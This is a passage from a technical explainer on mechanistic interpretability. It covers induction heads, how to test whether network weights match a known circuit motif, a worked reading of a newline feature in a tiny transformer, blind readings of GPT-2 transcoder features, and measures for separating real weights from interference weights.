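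For example, suppose a later red detector has a weight of 1 from an early red detector and −0.6 from an early orange detector. An orange patch activates the early red detector at 0.4 and the orange detector at 1. The later detector's total input is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it stays off. Without the negative weight, it would fire at 0.4. A red patch that activates the early red and orange detectors at 1 and 0.4 gives 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so the later detector still fires.

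In early layers, very different hues inhibit the target feature. By the later layers the network has already separated those hues, and the inhibition comes mostly from similar ones. Any layer has many negative weights, so it's also necessary to check that the inhibiting features detect patterns that would otherwise activate the target by mistake.

### Attention heads that continue repeated text

The best-known motif in transformers involves two attention heads in different layers. As *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) recounts, Elhage and colleagues identified it in 2021 in a two-layer model that had attention but no MLPs. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next:

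1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at "Lovelace" now also contains "the token before this was Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a later head called an induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Lovelace", because the key contains the copied "Ada".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position, which raises that token's logit.

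*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of one head enters the key of the other.

Much of the signature is in fixed weights. As *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) explains, the query-key matrix determines where an induction head attends, and the output-value matrix determines what it copies. Write $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, let $\mathbf{t}_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, and let $\mathbf{u}_a$ be the vector that gives token $a$'s logit. Leaving out normalisation and a constant scaling factor, the motif predicts the pattern in two large tables:

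$$M_{ab} = \mathbf{t}_a^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, \mathbf{t}_b \qquad\qquad C_{ab} = \mathbf{u}_a \cdot W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, \mathbf{t}_b$$

$M_{ab}$ measures how strongly the current token $a$ matches a position whose preceding token was $b$. $C_{ab}$ measures how much the head raises the logit of $a$ if it attends fully to $b$. In both tables, the entries with $a = b$ should be larger than the others.

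The weights are less informative about how much the head attends. Each token's share of the attention is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the matching token has a score of 6 and all the others have 0, the match gets 80% of the attention among 100 other tokens but only 29% among 1,000. The previous-token head is also harder to read from the weights, because it finds its target by position. In a model that adds a position vector to each token, we can calculate the scores between positions from the weights, but the content of the tokens also affects the attention. The tables also use raw embeddings, which are only part of the residual stream after an MLP has added to it.

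*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) looked for the motif in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides. A blank has no current token to match, so the query has to contain a neighbouring token instead. The study split the attention scores of induction heads into contributions from the token, its position and each earlier head. For heads that match on the previous token, the largest contribution on both the query side and the key side came from the previous-token head in layer 0. Heads that match on the next token had the same pattern with a next-token head. Copying was less consistent, with a representative head giving the copied token the highest logit for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. The head may still raise the right logit in many of the other cases, but a reader who expected $C_{aa}$ to be the largest entry every time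 would have rejected the match.

A more detailed reading can also show that a head is more specialised than the motif suggests. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into simpler components and applies this method to head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. On the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this head attends from the second "John" to "went". The two components that contributed most were labelled "names" and "token followed a name", and editing them removed the induction pattern entirely. These labels fit the motif, but they don't explain why the head attends to "went" rather than "and", which also follows a name. Either other components identify the particular name, or the labels miss something.

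Analyzing attention one head at a time may be a mistake. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also splits attention weights into components and found that most of the query and key components have non-zero weights in every head of their layer. The paper presents this as only weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads, because a non-zero weight can be unimportant. But if the computation is spread across heads, a motif defined as a link between two heads will capture only part of the mechanism.

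Copy suppression, another pattern described in the *Primer*, shows why the sign of the copying table matters. If an earlier head has made the model confident that a token from the context comes next, a copy suppression head attends to that token and *lowers* its logit. Such a head has negative entries $C_{aa}$. Its query also depends on the model's current prediction, which is in the residual stream and can't be read from the current token's embedding.

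### Why a match by eye is weak evidence

With so many weights to look at, people can easily find patterns that match by chance. If a researcher compares 200 grids of weights with five known patterns, and an unrelated grid has a 1% chance of being mistaken for each one, the researcher should expect about ten false matches.

Published examples are also cleaner than typical ones. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose four of the curve detectors because their weights were clean and evenly spaced. That is reasonable for a teaching diagram, but the diagram can't show how well the whole family fits the motif. For transformers, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticises research that analyses attention heads in isolation, because nobody has established that those heads are representative.

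Some arrangements look like a motif and have another cause:

- A union over cases looks much like a polysemantic neuron. The dog-head neuron receives positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads, and the neuron from the first section that responds to cats and cars must likewise get its excitation from unrelated sources. The weights have the same form, so the match depends on whether the inputs are versions of one thing, and therefore on how well the researcher has labelled them.
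- Two filters with opposite signs may look like a pair of detectors for opposite contrasts. They can also be a way of passing a signal through unchanged, because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. Shahverdi and colleagues found many such pairs in a network that had to reproduce its input and used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which the same equation holds.
- The architecture can impose a pattern on a whole layer. The horizontal bands in the last layers of some image networks, mentioned in the previous section, would match from one neuron to the next whatever the neurons detected.

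### How to test a match

It helps to write down the expected pattern before looking at the weights. For a curve detector, this would include which early detectors should excite it, which should inhibit it, where in the grid the large weights should lie, and how those weights should change for the next orientation. A prediction this specific can fail in several places, unlike "there should be curve-like structure", which can hardly fail.

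One simple way to score the fit for the curve detectors is to take the average weight from early detectors with the same orientation and subtract the average weight from those with the opposite one. We can then shuffle the orientation labels of the early detectors to see what scores would occur by chance. With four detectors there are only 24 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4%. With ten detectors there are over 3.6 million ways. The four clean examples are therefore not very strong evidence on this measure, although the shapes of their grids provide more.

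Random pairs of neurons are another useful comparison if they come from the same layers as the real pairs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used a similar control for attention heads. It removed random heads, matching the number of candidate induction heads in each layer, and repeated this with eight more seeds in each of its models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other. In Pythia 1B, removing random heads sometimes had a large effect, which depended mostly on which heads the seed selected. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction.

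The next check is to look for other members of the family. Cammarata and colleagues took images that activated one curve detector and rotated them. As one detector stopped firing, the next one started, and together they covered all orientations. The coverage was uneven, but neurons that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps, as do Gorton's SAE features. A missing member doesn't refute the motif, but the score should account for such exceptions. A neuron in the family may also have slightly different wiring or an extra input, and treating it as an exact copy would hide the difference.

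A more demanding check is to use the motif to build a feature by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this for curve detectors, and the hand-written detectors behaved much like the real ones on artificial curves.

### Do motifs recur across models?

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If it holds, a catalogue of motifs from one model is useful for reading the next. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

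This evidence is mostly about features, and similar activations aren't enough to show even that two models share a feature. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same images. To show that a *circuit* recurs, researchers would have to identify corresponding features in several layers of several models and then find the same weights between them.

Olah and colleagues ran a different kind of test by training a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network learned its own versions of several large families from InceptionV1, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for the way fur parts. They regard this as a successful prediction, and it supports their labels for those families. It is weak evidence that equivariance itself recurs, because the design imposed the rotations.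 The model also had very low accuracy.

The closest thing to a recurring curve circuit comes from vision transformers, which have attention and a residual stream but no large convolutional layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of three such models. In one model, they found second-layer features that respond to curves at particular angles and together cover the full circle. They then traced a feature for the upper half of a curve back through the network. Colour contrasts in layer 0 contributed to a line detector in layer 1, lines contributed to a curve detector in layer 2, and both lines and curves contributed to the final feature in layer 3. They consider this mechanism similar to the one in InceptionV1.

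The order of construction looks the same. But Kim and colleagues found the circuit by attribution and averaged each feature over all positions in the image, so their result can't show whether positive weights lie along the curve or whether they rotate with the target. Those two properties identify the motif in InceptionV1. They also examined only one feature and made the comparison by eye.

Most of the recent measurements on language models concern whether a circuit reappears when researchers repeat the search in the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC, an automated method that looks for the connections a model needs for a task, under five conditions with three independent draws of each. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87% to 89% turned up in just one of the three draws, depending on the model. The connections common to all five conditions were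 far more stable, but the share found in all three draws fell from 82% in Pythia-70m to 71% in Pythia-160m and 60% in Pythia-410m. A motif that includes a connection from a single search may therefore be partly noise.

The size of the unit also matters. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, detect repeated stretches of a sequence, and ran its circuit search with five random seeds. In each model, about 82% to 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four. For neurons, the figure was 36% in ESM-3 and 18% in ESM-C. Part of this difference may come from the method, which kept a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer.

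Even if the search results are stable, another model might learn a different circuit. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* warns against using a circuit to explain the subject a model was trained on, such as a disease, until the circuit has appeared in several models trained from different random starting points.

Even when two models learn the same thing, their weights may look different. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from a toy transformer and Pythia-70m that models with different random starts learn the same features only up to a rotation of the residual stream. It predicts that tools based on activations will transfer between models better than tools based on weights, even after researchers correct for the rotation.

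Virtual weights should be easier to compare across models than raw weights, because they stay the same when a model's internal space is rotated. Suppose an upstream feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and a downstream feature has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), so the virtual weight is 0.6. In a second model that differs by a 90-degree rotation, the vectors are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Every entry has changed, but the virtual weight is still 0.6. In transformers, it therefore makes more sense to look for motifs in the connections between matched features than in the weight matrices. Rotation is less of a problem for ReLU neurons. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so an arbitrary rotation of a layer would change the function the network computes.

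## Reading a language-model feature from start to finish

The newline feature mentioned earlier is a good one to follow through the whole procedure because sorting its weights by size gives the wrong answer. The feature comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by Turner, Wu and Batson, whose model is small enough that we can list every input to the feature.

### The model and its six families of weights

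The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of up to 1,024 tokens, and it was trained on English text and code. It encodes word order by adding a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP. The resulting virtual weights fall into six families.

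The 5,120 possible inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions. In the table, OV refers to what an attention head copies, and QK refers to where it attends.

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | An input to an output logit, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | An input to a transcoder feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21.0 million |
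| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to an output logit | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million |
| Tokens to logits through OV | An input to a logit, through one head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features through OV | An input to a feature, through one head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 83.9 million |
| QK | An input at the current token to an input at the token attended to | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 104.9 million |

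Of these roughly 331 million weights, 25,600 lead into any one feature, 5,120 directly and 20,480 through the four heads. Each starts at a token or position, so there are no upstream features to label. The transcoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the reading of a feature's inputs, because the feature's encoder vector reads the model's real residual stream.

The model has no normalisation, so the feature's pre-activation is exactly its bias plus four inputs:

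$$h = b + D_{\text{tok}} + D_{\text{pos}} + A_{\text{tok}} + A_{\text{pos}}$$

$D_{\text{tok}}$ and $D_{\text{pos}}$ are the direct inputs from the current token and its position, and each is a single virtual weight. $A_{\text{tok}}$ and $A_{\text{pos}}$ arrive through attention. To calculate $A_{\text{tok}}$, we multiply each head's attention to each token by that token's virtual weight through the head, and add up the results. $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the same sum for the positions of those tokens. The feature is active when the four inputs add up to more than its effective threshold, $\theta - b$.

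### Sorting the weights

The newline feature, number 1254, is also weakly active on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations are all in blocks of repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java, TypeScript or C#. Its weights to the logits are easy to read because they promote newlines and other whitespace as the next token.

The feature is active on newlines in code, but its direct incoming weights are confusing. Positions are at the top of the list, the newline token is far below them, and other whitespace is at the bottom. Someone who had only this list might conclude that the feature marks certain places in the context window.

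The list leaves out the input that positions provide through attention, which offsets their direct input. Turner, Wu and Batson measured both inputs at every position in 271 contexts: the 31 in which the feature was most active, 120 others in which it was active and 120 random ones. A straight line fitted to the two inputs had a slope of −0.993, so when one rose, the other fell by about the same amount. The slope and the fit's $r^2$ of 0.912 together imply that the variance of the sum is about a tenth of the variance of either input. At its largest, the sum was about 30% of the effective threshold, so position alone could not have activated the feature in any of these contexts.

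The paper doesn't explain why the two paths cancel. One possibility is that some heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and copy their position information with the opposite sign. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so the copy would offset the direct input.

### The role of attention and inhibition

With the position inputs reduced to a rough constant, only $D_{\text{tok}}$ and $A_{\text{tok}}$ can explain when the feature is active. Newline and other whitespace tokens attend to similar tokens in code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. Attention therefore detects the code-like context but doesn't distinguish a newline from an indent.

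The direct weights make that distinction. If $c$ is the roughly constant input from positions, the feature is active when

$$A_{\text{tok}} > (\theta - b) - c - D_{\text{tok}}$$

A negative direct weight raises the amount of attention input that a token needs. Suppose the effective threshold is 3 and positions contribute 0.5. With some invented but representative weights, four tokens might compare like this:

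| Current token | Direct weight | Attention input needed | Attention input received | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in code | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4 | Active |
| Indent in code | −3 | 5.5 | 4 | Off |
| Newline in prose | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | Off |
| "return" in code | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1 | Off |

The newline's own weight hardly matters. The feature is active on newlines in code because they receive the code signal and, unlike indents, have no strong negative weight to cancel it. The last row follows from the newline's position in the sorted list. Many tokens have larger direct weights than the newline, yet the feature isn't strongly active on them, so they must receive less input through attention.

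This is close to the specialisation motif from InceptionV1, where attention supplies the broad signal here and whitespace tokens supply the inhibition. It also fits the weak activations on some whitespace, which could occur when the attention input is large enough to overcome the inhibition. One could test this directly by setting all the negative whitespace weights to zero and checking whether the feature becomes active on indents in code.

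### Which parts came from the weights

The researchers needed activations for several parts of this explanation:

| Part of the reading | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The feature promotes newlines and other whitespace | Weights |
| Whitespace tokens inhibit it, and a newline excites it only weakly | Weights |
| Whitespace needs more attention input than a newline does | Weights and the threshold |
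| The position inputs nearly cancel | Attention patterns in 271 contexts |
| Newlines and other whitespace receive similar attention input | Attention patterns on real text |
| The whitespace and newline weights are among the most important | Estimated effects on the output over about 537 million tokens |
| The strongest activations are in declaration blocks | The 50 strongest examples |

The researchers noticed the inhibition when they ranked the weights by estimated effect, which moved the whitespace and newline weights to the top. They estimated the effects with counterfactual attributions because linearised ones would have missed the cases in which whitespace keeps the feature off.

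A reader with only the weights might have guessed that the feature was related to code, because the OV weights show which earlier tokens would excite it *if* a head attended to them. But how much a head attends to those tokens depends on everything else in the context. The researchers also knew from the start that the feature was active on newlines, so the example doesn't show that they could have worked that out from the feature's inputs.

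### Reading features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this way of reading transcoder features in 2024 and tried it on the harder version of the task. They picked nine random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and tried to work out what each one responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They did this to avoid confirmation bias, since a researcher who has seen the examples may look only for connections that fit them.

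The analysts could use all the weights, including de-embeddings, which rank the tokens that most excite a feature directly. They could also run the model on prompts and calculate activations and attributions, but they knew each prompt only by its number and weren't allowed to see its tokens. For feature 355 they went through these steps:

1. They ran 12,800 prompts and chose one of the 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. The activation was on token 37.
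2. They traced the largest contributions back through earlier features and attention heads. Some came from token 37 itself and others from earlier tokens, including 31, 35 and 36.
3. At token 37, two layer-0 features contributed strongly, and the top tokens in their de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its strongest virtual weights from layer 0 came from the same two features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.
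4. At token 36, they found a layer-0 feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, and at token 31 one for an opening bracket. At token 35, a layer-6 feature had strong virtual weights from one layer-0 feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones.
5. They repeated the analysis on another prompt, leaving out paths through the semicolon feature they had already explained. They found an opening bracket and a year again, along with a feature for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

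They correctly guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. The text of the first prompt turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Many of the strongest examples also had a comma before the year, but the analysis had not found a comma feature. To check whether it had missed one, the researchers compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the comma had little effect and the circuit correctly omitted it. Someone who had started from the examples could easily have included the comma in their explanation of the feature.

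In the same test, replacing all the earlier MLPs with transcoders reduced the activations to about 4.9 in both cases, roughly 40% of their original values. The transcoders preserved enough of the computation to identify the feature but not to predict how active it would be.

### Where the blind readings went wrong

Feature 235 depends almost entirely on the current token. Its main upstream feature, in layer 7, has strong virtual weights from layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The examples that activated feature 235 most strongly all contained "caught". The analysts had guessed that it would respond to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but none appeared in these examples, not even "captured", despite its strong virtual weight.

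They had also missed that the feature was sensitive to grammar. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction. When the researchers looked again for the effect of "was", they found only mild attributions to features for that word. Dunefsky and colleagues consider this study mostly successful.

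The analysis of feature 479 clearly failed. Much of the feature's input came through attention from many earlier tokens, and the analysts found several of these paths inconclusive. After seeing three prompts, they guessed that the feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated…". Many of the strongest examples fit this guess, but weaker ones were quite different, and the researchers concluded that the feature depends on the local context in a more general way. All three prompts came from the six with activations above 10, so the analysts had seen only the top of the activation range.

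Overall, they count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the successes, they correctly predicted that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In the other failure, they guessed "biology" for a feature that responds to several fields of study, including chemistry and economics. The sample is small, and the researchers judged their own guesses.

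The rules also allow more information than they seem to. Layer-0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so anyone who knows which ones are active can reconstruct much of the prompt, as happened with the citation. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore banned information about which layer-0 features were active, though they could still use those features' weights. Three of the five clean successes, apart from the uninterpretable feature, remain impressive under that rule: features for "All", for reports of what someone said in an interview, and for "though" or "although" at the start of a clause.

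Dunefsky and colleagues learned more from fixed weights through attention in another study, where they already knew the task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 37. They ran the model on 100 versions of this prompt and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. They then used fixed weights to trace these features back through one head in layer 9 to layer 0. The most strongly connected layer-0 features had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the model's 50,000 or so tokens are two-digit numbers, so this result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

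### Applying this to other features

Calculating how much input each token would need from elsewhere to cross the threshold helps in understanding inhibition. If the token that activates a feature has only a small weight, it's worth checking which other tokens receive the same excitation and what keeps the feature off for them. Testing tokens one at a time won't reveal this. For example, a newline by itself has no code before it to attend to, so it would probably fail the single-token check in WeightLens, even though this feature responds to newlines.

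If a source reaches the feature by more than one path, we should add up its contributions from all of them before ranking it. This matters most for sources that are always present. Every token has a position, so a large position weight may only offset something else. Adding also helps when the path changes between prompts. In the two citation prompts, information about the year reached feature 355 through different heads, one in layer 5 and the other in layer 2. Ranking the heads individually could make each look unreliable, even though the year mattered in both prompts.

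Adding up paths through attention requires data, because the weights alone don't determine the attention pattern. When attention contributes a lot to a feature, it therefore helps to look at real text, checking which earlier tokens the heads drew on as well as where the feature was active. *Circuit Insights* describes feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on names and things with no obvious common theme. After keeping only the tokens that contributed most through attention, the paper found that the text had either mentioned each of these things before or marked it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former".

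A guess from the weights is still worth writing down before reading the examples, as in the blind studies. The examples should include moderate and weak activations, because the wrong guess about feature 479 fit many of the strongest ones.

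## Identifying large weights that have no useful effect

The position weights that made the newline feature hard to read were useful because they offset another input. Interference weights can be just as large but have no useful effect. They exist only because features share a small space, and they would remain even if a dictionary recovered every feature perfectly.

### Why overlapping features have unwanted connections

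Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. A wheel feature writes (1, 0) to it and a tail feature writes (0.6, 0.8). A later car feature should depend on wheels but not on tails. If its encoder vector is (1, 0), its virtual weight from wheels is 1, but it also has a virtual weight of 0.6 from tails, which is interference.

Tilting the encoder vector to (1, −0.75) removes the weight from tails, as in the earlier example of features A and B. But if a leaf feature writes (0, −1), the tilt raises its weight to the car feature from 0 to 0.75. In two dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to an encoder vector all lie on one line, so features in any other direction will have some effect on the car feature, wanted or not.

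The same thing happens in larger spaces. If each of 100 features should connect only to its counterpart in a later layer, the ideal table of weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all 100 rows are linearly independent. If the weights pass through a 20-dimensional space, at most 20 rows can be independent, so the table can't match the ideal whatever directions represent the features.

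We can also calculate how large the unwanted weights must be. Suppose *n* features share *m* dimensions, and each has a single direction of length 1 for both reading and writing. The diagonal entries of the table are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *n*. At most *m* of them are non-zero, which means that their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries gives

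$$\text{mean squared unwanted weight} \;\ge\; \frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound is 0.04. A typical unwanted weight is therefore at least 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a wanted one.

These weights can remain after training because they often do little harm. If the car feature has its original encoder vector, (1, 0), and a bias of −0.7, a tail with an activation of 1 brings the total to −0.1, and the ReLU keeps the car feature off. A wheel with the same activation brings the total to 0.3. The tail causes an error only when it appears with a wheel, because the total is then 0.9 instead of 0.3. This error is rare if wheels and tails rarely appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this as a tradeoff in which a network represents more features but has to filter out the resulting interference with its non-linear steps.

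Researchers use the word "interference" slightly differently for features than for weights. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses it for any non-zero dot product between two feature directions, and treats positive ones as harmful because they can corrupt the reconstruction of a feature. But overlap between directions doesn't always hurt the model's predictions. If two features usually occur together, each is evidence for the other, so a positive weight between them may help.

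### A toy model with known connections

In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues studied the problem in a network whose intended connections they knew. It compresses its inputs into a smaller space and then tries to recover them:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Researchers had used this network to study how features share a space. Olah and colleagues treated it as a very simple circuit, in which each input should affect only its own output. The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^{\top}W$. Their first version had 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, in 20 dimensions. They stopped training early because the weights at that point looked more like those of a real language model.

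They give two definitions of interference:

- **Difference from an ideal weight.** Imagine a larger model with enough room for every feature, and train the weights between features directly. The observed weight is then the sum of the ideal weight and the interference: $U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + I_{ij}$.
- **Effect on the loss.** Set one virtual weight to zero and measure the change, $\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U_{ij}\!\to\!0) - L$. A weight is real if the loss rises noticeably, and interference if it stays the same or falls.

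Suppose the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.8. The first definition counts 0.3 of the observed weight as interference, while the second probably counts the whole weight as real, because the model would do worse without it. The first definition also has the odd consequence that if the larger model learns connections the small model did not learn, their absence from the small model counts as interference. The language-model results below use the second definition.

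Olah and colleagues then trained the network again from a different random seed and compared the two sets of weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs. The interference weights were independent between runs, so a large one in the first could be small or negative in the second. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

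This suggests a test for real models, but it can fail in two ways. The two models may learn different features, which leaves nothing to compare. They may also pack their features in the same optimal way, so that the interference matches too. Olah and colleagues ran into this second problem when they designed a more realistic toy model.

Regularity within one model isn't good evidence of a function either. In one fully trained version, the features formed pentagons, at angles of 72 and 144 degrees from each other. For vectors of length 1, that gives interference weights of about 0.31 and −0.81, repeated throughout the table. Someone who didn't know about the geometry might well look for a purpose behind these repeated values.

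Another version had two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These weights could be large because the features they connected were never active together, so the weights never caused errors.

### When real and interference weights are the same size

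In the first toy model, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference. Real language models are less convenient. A feature for base64 text that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 has real and interference weights of overlapping sizes, so a cut-off can't separate them. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the one-to-one connections with a sparse random matrix $A$:

$$\mathbf{y} = \text{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}), \qquad \mathbf{y}' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

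The left-hand formula is the computation to learn, and the right-hand one is the small network that has to learn it. The 128 features share 16 dimensions and are divided into eight blocks of 16. Features connect only within their block, and only a tenth of the possible connections there exist. About 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are therefore intended connections, or just over 1%. When intended connections are this rare, even a small proportion of unusually large interference weights can outnumber them among the largest weights.

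Measuring $\Delta L$ for every weight is easy at this size, but the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features, fewer than some current dictionaries contain, form $10^{14}$ possible pairs. Researchers therefore look for measures that need less compute and pick out roughly the same weights.

### Filters based on features that are active together

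Dunefsky and colleagues computed an average attribution for transcoder features that researchers now call expected residual attribution (ERA). It multiplies a virtual weight by the average activation of the upstream feature, counting only the inputs on which the target is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_j > 0)\, f_i\big]\; V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the upstream feature, $j$ is the target, and $\mathbf{1}(f_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs that activate the target strongly:

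$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

For example, suppose a target is active on ten tokens in a thousand, with an activation of 5 on five of them and 0.5 on the other five. Feature A has the largest weight to the target but is never active when the target is. Feature B has an activation of 2 on the five tokens where the target is at 5, and feature C has an activation of 2 on the five where it is at 0.5.

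| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Both filters remove A. Only TWERA separates B from C, which is useful if the target's weak activations are unrelated to its main meaning.

Both filters can also remove an important weight. If feature D has a weight of −3 and always keeps the target off, the two are never active together, so D scores zero, just as A does. A filter that relies on joint activity can't distinguish a perfectly effective inhibitor from a connection the model never uses. The filters can also raise the ranking of a weight close to zero if the two features are active together often enough.

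Olah and colleagues compared four easily computed measures in their toy model: the size of the weight, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if $\Delta L$ was above 0.0001. The measures looked much more promising when scored by how much of the total loss effect they recovered than by how many real weights they found, because missing a barely useful weight matters little. They describe this work as informal and say they have low confidence in it.

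### Effectiveness and helpfulness

ERA and TWERA measure what reaches the target feature, and the effect may go no further. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. A weight's Fisher effectiveness estimates how much the predicted probabilities would change without it:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

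Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the model's predicted distribution over tokens. If the weight leads directly to the logit of one token $j$, this simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero for a token that the model considers almost impossible or almost certain, since a small push then barely changes its probability. Suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The second weight is a third of the size and more than 200 times as effective.

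Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change makes the predictions better. Helpfulness does, because it is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, as in the second definition of interference. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, it has an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the actual next token. For a positive weight, the first term is negative and measures what the model would gain by taking probability away from $j$. The second term measures what it would lose when $j$ is correct.

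With $w = s = 1$ and $p_j = 0.3$, the first term is −0.21. Removing the weight therefore raises the loss by 0.79 when $j$ is the next token and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. The weight helps on average if $j$ comes next more than 21% of the time. This threshold lies between the probability of $j$ without the weight, about 14%, and its probability with the weight, 30%. If $j$ never comes next, a positive weight can only raise the loss.

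Effectiveness takes little compute for weights that lead to logits, because the expectation doesn't contain $w$, so one pass through the data gives the statistics for all of these weights. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that lead to features or affect attention, and its sign is hard to establish because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner, Wu and Batson measured effectiveness for every virtual weight in their one-layer model but estimated helpfulness across the whole model only from random samples.

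They advise against reading much into the change from ERA and TWERA to effectiveness, since the measures give similar results. The main improvements are that effectiveness measures the effect on the output and that their version for weights into features accounts for inhibition.

### Three lists of large weights

The clearest interference weight in the one-layer model leads from the token "IN" to the token "utions". It matters when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token after "IN" should be "E". The model predicts "E" correctly, but none of its three paths ranks "E" highest. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first, attention ranks "ely" first and the MLP ranks "ATION" first. "E" ranks highest overall because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

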